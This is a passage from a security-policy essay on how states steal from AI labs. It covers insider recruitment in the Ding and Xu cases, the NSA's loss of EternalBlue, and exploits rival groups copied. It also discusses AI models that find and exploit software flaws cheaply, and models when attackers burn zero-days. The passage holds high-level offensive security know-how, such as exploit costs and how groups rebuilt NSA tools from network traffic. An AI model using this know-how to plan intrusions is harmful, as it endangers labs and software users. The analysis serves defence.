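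Judge Vince Chhabria called this inference a "real stretch", according to Courthouse News, and threw out the espionage convictions in August (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood. In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay over $189,000 in restitution. Business Today (2026) reports that he was also fined $25,000, while Miller (2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*) puts the fine at $2,500. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

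The courts have established that Ding stole from Google, but not that any state was involved. The indictment's account of his links to China mentions companies, investors and the talent programme, but no intelligence officer. That is a problem for defenders who hope to force states to use up valuable agents and tools. Zhisuan planned to sell its services to Chinese government agencies and universities. If it had succeeded, the Chinese state could have benefited from Google's secrets without recruiting anyone or risking an officer. Ding also took far more than Xu got from GE, and his sentence was less than a twentieth as long.

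### What the AI labs are doing

By late 2026, the leading AI labs were hiring former counterintelligence staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that relies partly on anonymous sources. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years runs its corporate security. The company closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

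Anthropic also wrote in its stock-market filing that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. Companies can face lawsuits over false statements in such filings, so this is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation. It doesn't show that a state sent the applicants, who may have just wanted the salary. The company also warned that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join, but didn't report that this had happened.

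The incidents behind the investigation are a mixed group:

- Prosecutors have charged a Russian with stalking staff of Palantir, an American data company. A charge is not a conviction.
- Somebody put a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. The device had to get past the front door, perhaps with a visitor or an employee, but finding one doesn't reveal who sent it.
- Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports that included a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A Justice Department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according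 to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

None of these is a proven case of a state recruiting someone inside an AI lab, but the hiring suggests that the labs take the possibility seriously, and they have reason to. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes a policy in which the company promised controls against "basic insider risk" but left "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. The company's August 2026 risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders.

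### Whether hardening pushes states towards people

A state will presumably recruit more people as computers become harder to hack, but the GE and Google cases don't confirm this. Neither shows an intelligence service turning to recruitment at a company after that company improved its technical defences.

Evidence at Xu's trial showed one unit combining recruited insiders with hacking. In 2013 Xu recruited insiders at a French engine maker's plant in China. One of them put malware on a visiting French colleague's work computer to give the ministry access to the company's network in France. Xu later gave instructions to destroy the malware and followed the cover-up. The hotel-room copying also combined the two methods, since it relied on an invitation to bring the computer within reach.

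When an operation needs both a person and a technical attack, better computer security can make the person less useful too. An insider who plants malware achieves nothing if the lab's computers run only approved programs. In other cases, security makes the service ask more of the insider. Xu wanted Zheng to bring the laptop and also copy his files to a portable drive, which prosecutors said was a backup in case Xu couldn't open the files on the laptop. This is the closest the case comes to showing a technical obstacle shifting work onto a person, and it is weak evidence for a general trend.

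States also don't need to wait for labs to harden their defenses before recruiting insiders. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting research ideas, experts rated attacks that rely on people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Counting known cases wouldn't settle whether hardening drives recruitment, because recruitment tends to come to light through informants and trials, and hacking through security companies. A change in the proportion of recruitment to hacking cases may only mean that one kind of investigator has been busier.

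### Whether one insider is enough

The draft standard for the highest security level would require two people to approve critical operations on a model. Suppose that each employee a service approaches agrees to help with probability $r$ and reports the approach with probability $d$. Otherwise they refuse and say nothing, and the service tries someone else. Its chance of recruiting $k$ people before anyone reports it is

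$$\left(\frac{r}{r+d}\right)^k.$$

With $r$ at 5% and $d$ at 10% (both invented), the service has a one-in-three chance of recruiting one insider but only a one-in-nine chance of recruiting two. It can improve these odds by choosing carefully whom to approach, which is why Ji's background reports were useful. If $r$ and $d$ are both 5%, the chances rise to one in two and one in four. The calculation assumes that the service has plenty of people to approach, but it may run out of candidates at a lab where only a dozen people can approve a transfer. Each recruit can also still confess later, as Zheng did.

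But the second person doesn't always have to be a spy. While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at Google on three days to make him seem to be at work. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. A badge scan is a much smaller favour than approving a copy of the weights, but people may approve a trusted co-worker's request without examining it. An insider might also plant malware on the second approver's computer, as Xu's agent did on the French employee's, and approve the request in their name.

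A two-person rule stops a lone insider only if the second person actually checks what the first is doing, on a machine the first cannot tamper with. If the rule works, the intelligence service needs another recruit or an exploit for that machine, and either can expose the operation.

### Ideas that leave in people's heads

Two-person rules do little to protect research ideas, because an engineer can remember them without anyone's approval. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper "algorithmic insights." These can leak through a conversation, a conference talk or a screen that someone else can see. The report lists 44 ways attackers could get them, compared with 38 for weights.

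The ideas are worth a lot. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, a company whose methods are a year out of date needs

$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8$$

times as much computing power for the same result, and after two years it needs eight times as much. An engineer who leaves a lab takes knowledge that loses value at roughly this rate. A state may therefore prefer an agent who stays and keeps reporting, and such an agent needs a handler, who can be caught. But a rival company can hire the engineer openly, and another after that, without any intelligence service taking a risk.

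Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalisation, which means dividing up information so that few people know a whole method. They think an ordinary company can probably reach the first three of their five security levels, which include formal programmes for detecting disloyal insiders. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, with government help for some of these measures. These restrictions would disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because weights can stay on a few servers while researchers have to talk to each other. A lab might therefore reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas.

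## EternalBlue and other exploits that agencies lost

Intelligence agencies have trouble keeping their own secrets too. The NSA lost EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files, to a group that published it for anyone to use. Former NSA officials told the Washington Post about the exploit in May 2017, and outsiders seldom learn this much about how an agency weighs an exploit's value against the danger of losing it.

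### Why the NSA kept it

EternalBlue could take over a Windows computer across a network without any action by the user. According to Schneier on Security's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, officials described both how useful the exploit was and how much the NSA worried about others using it. The NSA used it for more than five years, even though many American national-security and infrastructure systems ran the same vulnerable software.

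In Axelrod and Iliev's model, an exploit that works on so many targets is very valuable, and telling the software's maker about the flaw loses all that value at once. The model has no term for what others might do with the same flaw, which is what worried the NSA.

Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen the exploit. Most of the dates below come from *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security company Check Point.

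| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish samples of NSA tools and offer to auction the rest |
| 8 January 2017 | They publish a list of files, which shows that they have EternalBlue and related exploits |
| 14 February | Microsoft postpones its monthly patches |
| 14 March | Microsoft patches the flaw |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread |

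Goodin gives no date for the NSA's warning. If it came in August, Microsoft took about seven months to release a patch. If it came after the January list, the NSA had known for nearly five months that somebody had at least some of its tools before it warned Microsoft.

In either case, the NSA gave up an exploit it was about to lose anyway. Unlike the Exchange hackers, who rushed to use theirs before the patch, the NSA had a good reason to get the flaw fixed, because American computers had it and a stranger could now exploit it.

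WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread by itself. The patch had been available for 59 days, but many people hadn't installed it. Goodin says NSA officials had also failed to tell the outside world how serious the flaw was. Fortune (2017) reported victims in at least 150 countries. NotPetya, which used some of the same leaked tools, followed in June. Both attacks did billions of dollars of damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019), though Itkin and Cohen put WannaCry's damage in the hundreds of millions.

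Brad Smith of Microsoft accused the government of "stockpiling" flaws and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. The comparison is a little convenient for Microsoft, which had written the faulty code. It is also imperfect because a copied exploit, unlike a stolen missile, stays with its owner, who may keep using it for years without knowing that anyone else has it.

### How the American government decides

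The NSA is not supposed to make these decisions alone. Since 2010 the government has had a Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which a board of agencies decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for hacking. Some of the agencies mainly want to break into computers and others mainly want to protect them. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains how it works:

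1. The agency that finds a flaw recommends keeping or disclosing it.
2. The other agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their operations. If they can't agree, the board votes.
3. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so.
4. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders every year. It also has one business day to reconsider after learning that criminals or foreign adversaries are using the flaw.

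The process's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), lists the interests that favour disclosure: public cybersecurity, the core of the internet, critical infrastructure, information systems and the economy. These should prevail unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that anyone can weigh these interests reliably. Even Microsoft finds it hard to know which medical devices or cash machines contain a given piece of its code.

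The other agencies probably had no say when the NSA first decided to keep EternalBlue. Michael Daniel, President Obama's former cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and it did so internally. If the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years by early 2017, it had started by early 2012. The yearly reviews should have brought the flaw before the full board later, but Schneier on Security notes that it isn't clear whether they covered every flaw.

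The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the only official figures. The government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, ten of which it had reviewed and kept in earlier years. Officials used to say they disclosed more than 90% of the flaws they reviewed. If that was still true in 2023, they kept at most four.

But the process exempts flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government under a similar understanding, so an agency that buys most of its exploits could keep far more than four. A count also gives EternalBlue the same weight as a flaw in a program that hardly anyone uses. In *After the Flood*, Daniel (2026) argues that the process needs to change because AI is about to uncover many more flaws.

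### Exploits that a rival copied

At least two Chinese groups had versions of NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. The first was Buckeye, also called APT3, which researchers have linked to China's Ministry of State Security. On 31 March 2016 it attacked a target in Hong Kong using DoublePulsar, an NSA backdoor, and an hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. Symantec's *Buckeye* notes that this version of DoublePulsar differed from the one that leaked a year later and supported newer versions of Windows. That makes the leak an unlikely source, but Symantec could not establish where Buckeye got the tool.

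Lechtik and Grossman (2019) argue in *UPSynergy* that Buckeye rebuilt an NSA exploit from recorded network traffic. Windows computers identify each file-sharing session with a number that changes each time. Buckeye's tool had some of these numbers built in, as if its developers had copied them from a recording. It also contained unused fragments of other messages and what looked like someone's computer name and username.

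Their best evidence that Buckeye didn't have the NSA's own files is that it lacked an NSA exploit called EternalSynergy. The NSA exploit that Buckeye seems to have copied, EternalRomance, relied on a weakness that Microsoft had removed in Windows 8. EternalSynergy already got around this, but Buckeye found a new zero-day to solve the same problem, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had the files.

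Lechtik and Grossman call this speculation, but the traces in the code make a recording quite likely. The source of the recording is less clear. They think the NSA attacked a Chinese machine that Buckeye was monitoring, though Buckeye could have been watching a machine it had hacked in another country.

Buckeye later used its tool in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, probably to steal information. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News it was surprising that nobody had noticed for two years. In March 2017, Microsoft fixed the flaw that both Buckeye and the NSA had used, but it didn't fix Buckeye's own zero-day until March 2019. Somebody compiled another version of the tool eleven days after the second patch.

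The second group, APT31, had an exploit that gave an intruder who was already on a Windows computer full control of it. Itkin and Cohen named it Jian and found that it was a copy of a 2013 NSA exploit called EpMe. Both contained the same arbitrary numbers and the same pair of characters, which make no sense together in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Jian also had code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw it exploited. EpMe included that code because it shared it with another NSA exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had evidently copied the code without understanding what it was for.

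The core of Jian is dated October 2014, nearly two years before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Developers can forge such dates, as Duqu's did, but other traces in the file also point to 2015 or earlier. The copying is therefore about as well established as copying of this kind can be. How APT31 got the original is still a guess. Itkin and Cohen suggest that it may have captured the files when the NSA attacked a Chinese target, or when the NSA attacked a network elsewhere that APT31 was also watching. They also suggest that APT31 may have broken into the NSA's own infrastructure.

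The American defence company Lockheed Martin eventually caught Jian and reported it to Microsoft. This suggests that APT31 had used it on an American target. Microsoft's patch in March 2017 also disabled the NSA's original exploit. So even a careful agency can lose an exploit because a thief was careless with the copy.

### Exploits that leaked or went on sale

Nobody has shown publicly how the Shadow Brokers got their files. Keller (2019), in *An NSA cyber weapon is reportedly being used against American cities*, repeats a report that the files came from Harold Martin, a former contractor. Martin pleaded guilty to taking classified material home over more than 20 years, but his plea doesn't establish that the Shadow Brokers got any of it.

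The route is much better documented in the case of Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, a cybersecurity unit of the American defence company L3Harris. Over three years, Williams stole at least eight exploit components that the company was supposed to sell only to the American government and select allies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He sold them to a Russian broker. CyberScoop reported that a judge sentenced Williams to more than seven years in prison and that the US Treasury sanctioned the broker.

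The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives the price as up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. That is at most about $500,000 per component if there were eight. Prosecutors also argued that the tools "would have allowed Russia to access millions of digital devices". This describes a potential use and is not evidence that the broker passed the tools to the Russian government or that anyone used them.

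No target had to detect anything for the agencies to lose these exploits. In the model, the risk of such a theft lowers persistence. An agency that suspects its suppliers are leaking has less reason to save an exploit instead of using it on an AI lab.

Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit that Google's researchers described in March 2026, passed through at least three sets of hands. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counts 23 exploits in five complete chains, covering every version of iOS from September 2019 to December 2023. Google saw these users in 2025:

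| When | Who used it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of a surveillance company | A few chosen targets |
| Summer | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | Criminals operating from China | Any iPhone user who opened one of their fake finance websites |

The criminals wanted cryptocurrency, and their software searched victims' notes for phrases such as "bank account". They once carelessly deployed a test version, which exposed the exploits and their internal names.

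Apple had already patched all the flaws when Google saw Coruna in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). The first user was therefore attacking people who had not updated their phones for about a year. By then the exploits had little secrecy left to protect, so it is unsurprising that later users chose their victims less carefully.

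Two of the exploits, Photon and Gallium, attack flaws that Operation Triangulation had used as zero-days. Gallium uses the undocumented chip feature, which ended up helping thieves empty cryptocurrency wallets. Triangulation's developers may not have written these two exploits, because Kaspersky had described the flaws publicly in December 2023 and another developer could have written new exploits for them. Google says it is "unclear" how the kit passed from one user to the next and suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

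### What a copy adds to the attacker's loss

A state that attacks an AI lab with a zero-day risks giving the lab's government a working copy. Let $c$ be the extra chance that somebody uses such a copy against the attacker's own country, and $H$ the harm this would do, measured on the same scale as the stakes. The attacker should then go ahead only if

$$s > w(P - S)V + cH.$$

In the earlier die-roll example, a service already using its best exploit elsewhere would lose 5.96 by exposing it at a lab, so weights worth 6 were just worth stealing. If $c$ is 10% and $H$ is 1 (both invented values), the loss rises to 6.06, which is more than the weights are worth.

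A larger $H$ would deter more, but agencies probably don't give it much weight. The NSA worried that EternalBlue would get loose but still used it for more than five years. It may not have known that Buckeye had a related exploit, and an attacker can't be deterred by captures it never hears about. $H$ also leaves out harm to anybody the attacker doesn't care about. The school in Belgium and most of WannaCry's victims had no part in the contest between the NSA and its rivals.

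If a lab recovers a state's exploit and tells only its own government, officials may keep the flaw secret for their own use, leaving everyone else exposed. Telling the software's maker directly is safer for other people, although the SharePoint attacks suggest that such reports can leak. The lab should also move its recordings of the attack to a computer that the intruder can't reach, since Buckeye may have needed little more than a recording to build its own version.

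## How scarce zero-days are now that AI models find them

Making states burn zero-days works only if zero-days are hard to replace. Software makers have relied on the same scarcity. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, admits that it never expected to eliminate every exploit. It tried to make exploits so expensive that few attackers could afford one and those few would not burn it casually. In 2026, AI models made software flaws much easier to find.

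### What a private stockpile showed

The best data on how long zero-days last predates the AI models that now find them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 exploits that a private research group, which they call BUSBY, collected between 2002 and 2016. On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit.

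These figures suggest that an agency can wait without much risk of losing an exploit. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, persistence is the chance that an unused resource, here an exploit, will still work in the next period, here a year. It is about 0.94 if 5.7% of exploits are lost each year, and about 0.87 if exploits last 6.9 years on average and the risk of loss is the same every year.

Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for why outsiders so seldom found the same flaws. The flaws may be very hard to find, or there may be so many that two searchers rarely hit on the same one. Rare rediscovery therefore doesn't show that exploits are scarce. An agency that loses an exploit will struggle to replace it if flaws are hard to find, but if they are plentiful, it can pick another flaw and have a working exploit again after about three weeks. Ablon and Bogart think any serious attacker can get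 an affordable zero-day "for almost any target", although they also say that short supply can push prices up dramatically.

*Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) points out other limits of the study. All the exploits came from one group, whose habits may be unusual. The study also counts only flaws that became public, so it leaves out rival agencies that find the same flaws and keep them secret, as well as thieves like whoever took EternalBlue from the NSA.

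### What investigators have caught states using

Google counts the zero-days that attackers used before a patch existed. It found 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Google tied at least ten of the 2025 zero-days to Chinese spying groups, double the 2024 number but fewer than the 12 in 2023. For the first time, it attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware companies than to states' own spying groups.

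Ten zero-days a year is a small number for a country with as many hacking teams as China. It may be using them sparingly, but Google can count only the ones somebody caught. Many of those were in firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network. Most such devices can't run the software that detects intruders, so Charrier and colleagues think their figure for these devices is too low.

China also has sources of flaws that other countries lack. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) explains that China requires newly discovered flaws to be reported to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The state then either passes a flaw on to the software's maker or keeps it for hacking, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing by the think tank IAPS. Ellis cites research showing that China's public database publishes flaws before the American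 one does 43% of the time, but only 3% of the time when Chinese state hackers are using the flaw, which suggests that officials hold those entries back.

China may also lose less when someone detects an exploit. Ellis quotes an Atlantic Council study that found "truly burning a capability is much rarer in China", because the best teams pass exploits on to less skilled teams, often after a victim has detected the first use.

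### What Mythos Preview can do, and what it costs

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to about 50 partners so they could fix their software before others had similar models. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

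*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. The researchers gave the model a program with its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and had another copy discard trivial reports.

| Task | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
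| 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets a stranger crash the machine | Under $20,000 |
| Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library | Several important flaws, one of them 16 years old | About $10,000 |
| An exploit for a known Linux flaw | Full control, starting from an ordinary user's account | Under $1,000 and half a day |
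| An exploit combining two known Linux flaws | The same | Under $2,000 and less than a day |

The OpenBSD search cost an average of a few hundred dollars per finding. Mythos Preview was also much better than earlier models at turning flaws into exploits. In a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it produced 181 working exploits, while the earlier Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. On FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview took several hours to find a 17-year-old flaw and write an exploit that gives a stranger full control of a server. BUSBY's developers typically needed three weeks just to write an exploit for a flaw they had already found.

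These costs can't fairly be compared with the millions that a zero-click phone exploit can cost, because the two Linux exploits require the attacker to be on the machine already and depend on a feature that most hardened machines disable. Even after several thousand scans, Mythos Preview hadn't produced an exploit that could take over the Linux kernel remotely. It also failed to build one for a flaw it had found in a virtual machine monitor, the software that isolates cloud customers from each other. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that merely make an attack tedious to become much weaker, and hard barriers to remain useful.

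Schneier denies in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, flaws are even less scarce than Anthropic's results suggest, because more people already have a model that can find them.

### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

By 2 November 2026, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 possible flaws, many of them not checked by an outside firm, to 680 projects, and knew that the projects had fixed 629. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), gives the dashboard's May figures as 1,596 reports to 281 projects. Reports had tripled in just over five months, but only about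 one in eight had led to a known fix.

How quickly flaws get fixed depends on how fast people can work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report, and then a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to write the patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic's own figures need some caution too. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared them about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, but Anthropic's detailed ledger listed only 202. Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Only one of five findings Mythos reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a real vulnerability.

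Mozilla did much better. Its Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, according to Techzine. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A company with a paid security team can evidently keep up, at least for one program.

Once a patch is out, it also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the patch a "roadmap to the bug". IAPS cites data showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours by April 2026. If a lab takes a week to install updates, a state may therefore be able to break in without using a zero-day.

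Attackers still use only a small fraction of the flaws they could. About 48,000 flaws were published in 2025, and CISA added around 240 to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting. Attackers didn't use the rest partly because they didn't have time to build exploits for them. Models that write exploits in hours could remove that limit.

### What may happen to the stockpiles

Mozilla expects defenders to win because "the defects are finite" and developers can now hope to find them all. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could pay experts to spend months looking for one bug that automated tools would miss. Mozilla has found no type of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, so defenders can now search just as thoroughly at low cost. Schneier (2026) agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that this favours defenders, provided they can get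 patches to users quickly.

AI models may be finding different flaws from the ones that agencies hoard. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private exploit developers look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different methods. Most of the Mythos discoveries that Anthropic has described are memory errors in open-source programs, while states often attack phones and network equipment whose code is secret. Mythos Preview has found flaws by reconstructing source code from finished programs, but a device stays vulnerable if its owner never installs the fix.

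Some evidence suggests that the flaws AI models find overlap with the ones attackers use. Ablon and Bogart inferred that the flaws governments use are likely to be old, and Mythos Preview has found many that went unnoticed for ten or twenty years. Garrity counted 18 findings that other people had patched before Anthropic reported them, although those people may also have been using AI. Ellis gives the strongest example, in which Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in the database software SQLite that, by Google's separate assessment, attackers were preparing to use. This shows that there is some overlap, but gives little indication of how much.

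Others expect attackers to replace exploits at least as fast as they lose them. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), Kevin Mandia and two other experts warn that AI finds bugs faster than anyone can fix them, and that attackers will benefit for about two years. IAPS thinks a state with enough computing power could stop stockpiling exploits and search a target's software whenever it needs a way in. In April, IAPS estimated that Chinese AI was about seven months behind American AI, which would mean China reaching the level of Mythos Preview by November.

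This forecast is most convincing for software that nobody fixes promptly. In a program like Firefox, attackers search code that defenders have already searched with a similar or better model, and each flaw the defenders fix is one fewer to find. Attackers might get around this by stealing internal documents, which could help them find flaws that outsiders would miss. Charrier and colleagues report that hackers linked to China targeted such documents at technology companies in 2025, possibly including source code.

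A third possibility is that agencies will use their stockpiled zero-days before the flaws are found and patched, which would be a slower version of the rush on Exchange servers. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, an online post whose author says they have no cybersecurity background, raises this question about Glasswing.

The post gives several reasons for doubt. Besides the question of overlap, it suggests that agencies expecting to have powerful models soon may value their old exploits less and so feel less urgency. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, because an agency that values an exploit less has less reason to save it. Some agencies already have such models. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, parts of the NSA lost access to a later version, Mythos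 5, in June. That doesn't show whether they had been using it to look for flaws.

The post also argues that the best targets may be worth waiting for, even if an exploit might expire first. In the version of the model with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an agency should use an exploit only when the stakes reach 8 if persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4. The threshold is still 8 if persistence falls to 0.6 and stealth to 0.3, but it drops to 2 if they fall to 0.3 and 0.15. In the model, large prizes therefore justify waiting after a moderate fall in persistence but not a severe one. Google's count for 2026 may be the first sign of whether agencies are rushing, though it will miss whatever they managed to hide.

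### What shorter lives do to the price of burning

The same model shows how much a watchful lab could lose from this change. Suppose again that stakes are the roll of a die, that stealth at ordinary targets is half of persistence, and that the lab is certain to expose any exploit used against it. An attacker who burns an exploit on the lab then gives up $wPV$, where $w$ is 0.9.

| Persistence $P$ | Value $V$ | Price at the lab | Stakes at which the attacker goes ahead |
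|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94, from BUSBY's yearly losses | 6.88 | 5.82 | 6 |
| 0.8, as in the earlier examples | 5.77 | 4.15 | 5 or 6 |
| 0.5 | 4.52 | 2.03 | 3 or more |
| 0.3 | 4.05 | 1.09 | 2 or more |

Low persistence reduces what an attacker loses by burning an exploit, both because the exploit is worth less to its owner and because it will probably stop working soon even if it's never used against the lab. When persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.3, perfect detection stops attacks on only one roll in six, down from four. The drop is larger for the very stealthy exploit from the earlier examples. If its stealth stays at seven-eighths of its persistence, the loss from burning it falls from 6.81 to 1.24.

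How far persistence falls depends on how many flaws are fixed as well as how many are found. Suppose models find 70% of the flaws in a program within a year. If the maintainers fix them all, an exploit for that program has a persistence of at most 0.3. If they fix only one in eight, as with the flaws Anthropic has reported so far, persistence could still be about 0.91, and the price 5.4.

When software has many known but unfixed flaws, an attacker who loses an exploit can easily replace it, so the loss is small however long the exploit would have lasted. The loss is also small when flaws are fixed quickly, because the exploit would soon have stopped working anyway. Losing an exploit hurts most after software makers have fixed nearly everything that models can find. Exploits for the few remaining flaws would be hard to replace, and might last for years because nobody else can find those flaws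 either. Firefox may reach that point fairly soon. Most software won't, so for the next few years a lab should expect states to be less careful with their exploits than they were in the past.

### The software around the weights

A lab can do a lot to secure the software it runs, even though it can't fix everyone else's. It decides which programs run near the weights and can keep them few and small. It also has some of the best models for searching those programs for vulnerabilities, often before anyone else has them. Anthropic has promised to scan every open-source package it adopts from now on.

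Several layers of well-searched software make this much more effective. Suppose an attacker needs one flaw in each of three layers, and that each flaw it holds has a 30% chance of surviving the lab's search. With a single flaw per layer, the whole chain survives with probability

$$0.3^3 = 0.027.$$

With three flaws for each layer, the attacker still has a working chain with probability

$$\left(1 - 0.7^3\right)^3 \approx 0.28.$$

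If each flaw still had BUSBY's old 94% chance of surviving a year, even the single chain would have had an 83% chance of lasting the year. The calculation assumes the flaws survive independently. If some are of a kind the lab's models can't recognise, the attacker's odds are better than this.

This protection comes mainly from making a way in harder to find. An exploit for software that only the lab uses doesn't work elsewhere, so the attacker wouldn't lose access to other targets if it were exposed. That loss would require a flaw in widely used software, such as Linux or a popular firewall. If a lab searches its own code thoroughly, flaws in common software may become the easiest way in, and the attacker would then lose more if the exploit were exposed.

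A lab that searches for flaws gives attackers another reason to break in. Anthropic's security partners have confirmed flaws that the company hasn't yet had the capacity to report, and thousands of those it has reported have no known fix. An intruder who copied the details could use them against other targets until the software's makers fixed the flaws. The stolen flaws might replace, many times over, the exploit that the intruder burned to get in. The lab should therefore isolate those details from its ordinary office network as strictly as it isolates the weights.

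## How quickly and how surely state intruders are named

If AI models make exploits easier to replace, losing one matters less to a state, and blame becomes a larger part of what it risks. The size of that risk depends on how accurately and quickly investigators can identify who was behind an intrusion, and whether anyone else can check their answer.

### From malware to a government's orders

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) separates three things an investigator might try to identify: the machine an attack came from, the person at the keyboard, and the party ultimately responsible. Getting from the machine to the responsible party usually takes three steps.

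Analysts first link the intrusion to earlier ones. *Six signals for threat attribution* lists six kinds of evidence: the victim, the intruders' aims, their methods, their tools, their servers, and traces of identity. No single match proves much, because groups share tools and rent the same servers. Analysts therefore collect similar intrusions into a cluster, give it a temporary name, and call it a group only once several kinds of evidence agree, as TrendAI's *Threat attribution framework* describes. Each company picks its own names, so CISA's *Russia State-Sponsored Cyber Threat* lists one set of SVR hackers as APT29, the Dukes, CozyBear and Nobelium/Midnight Blizzard.

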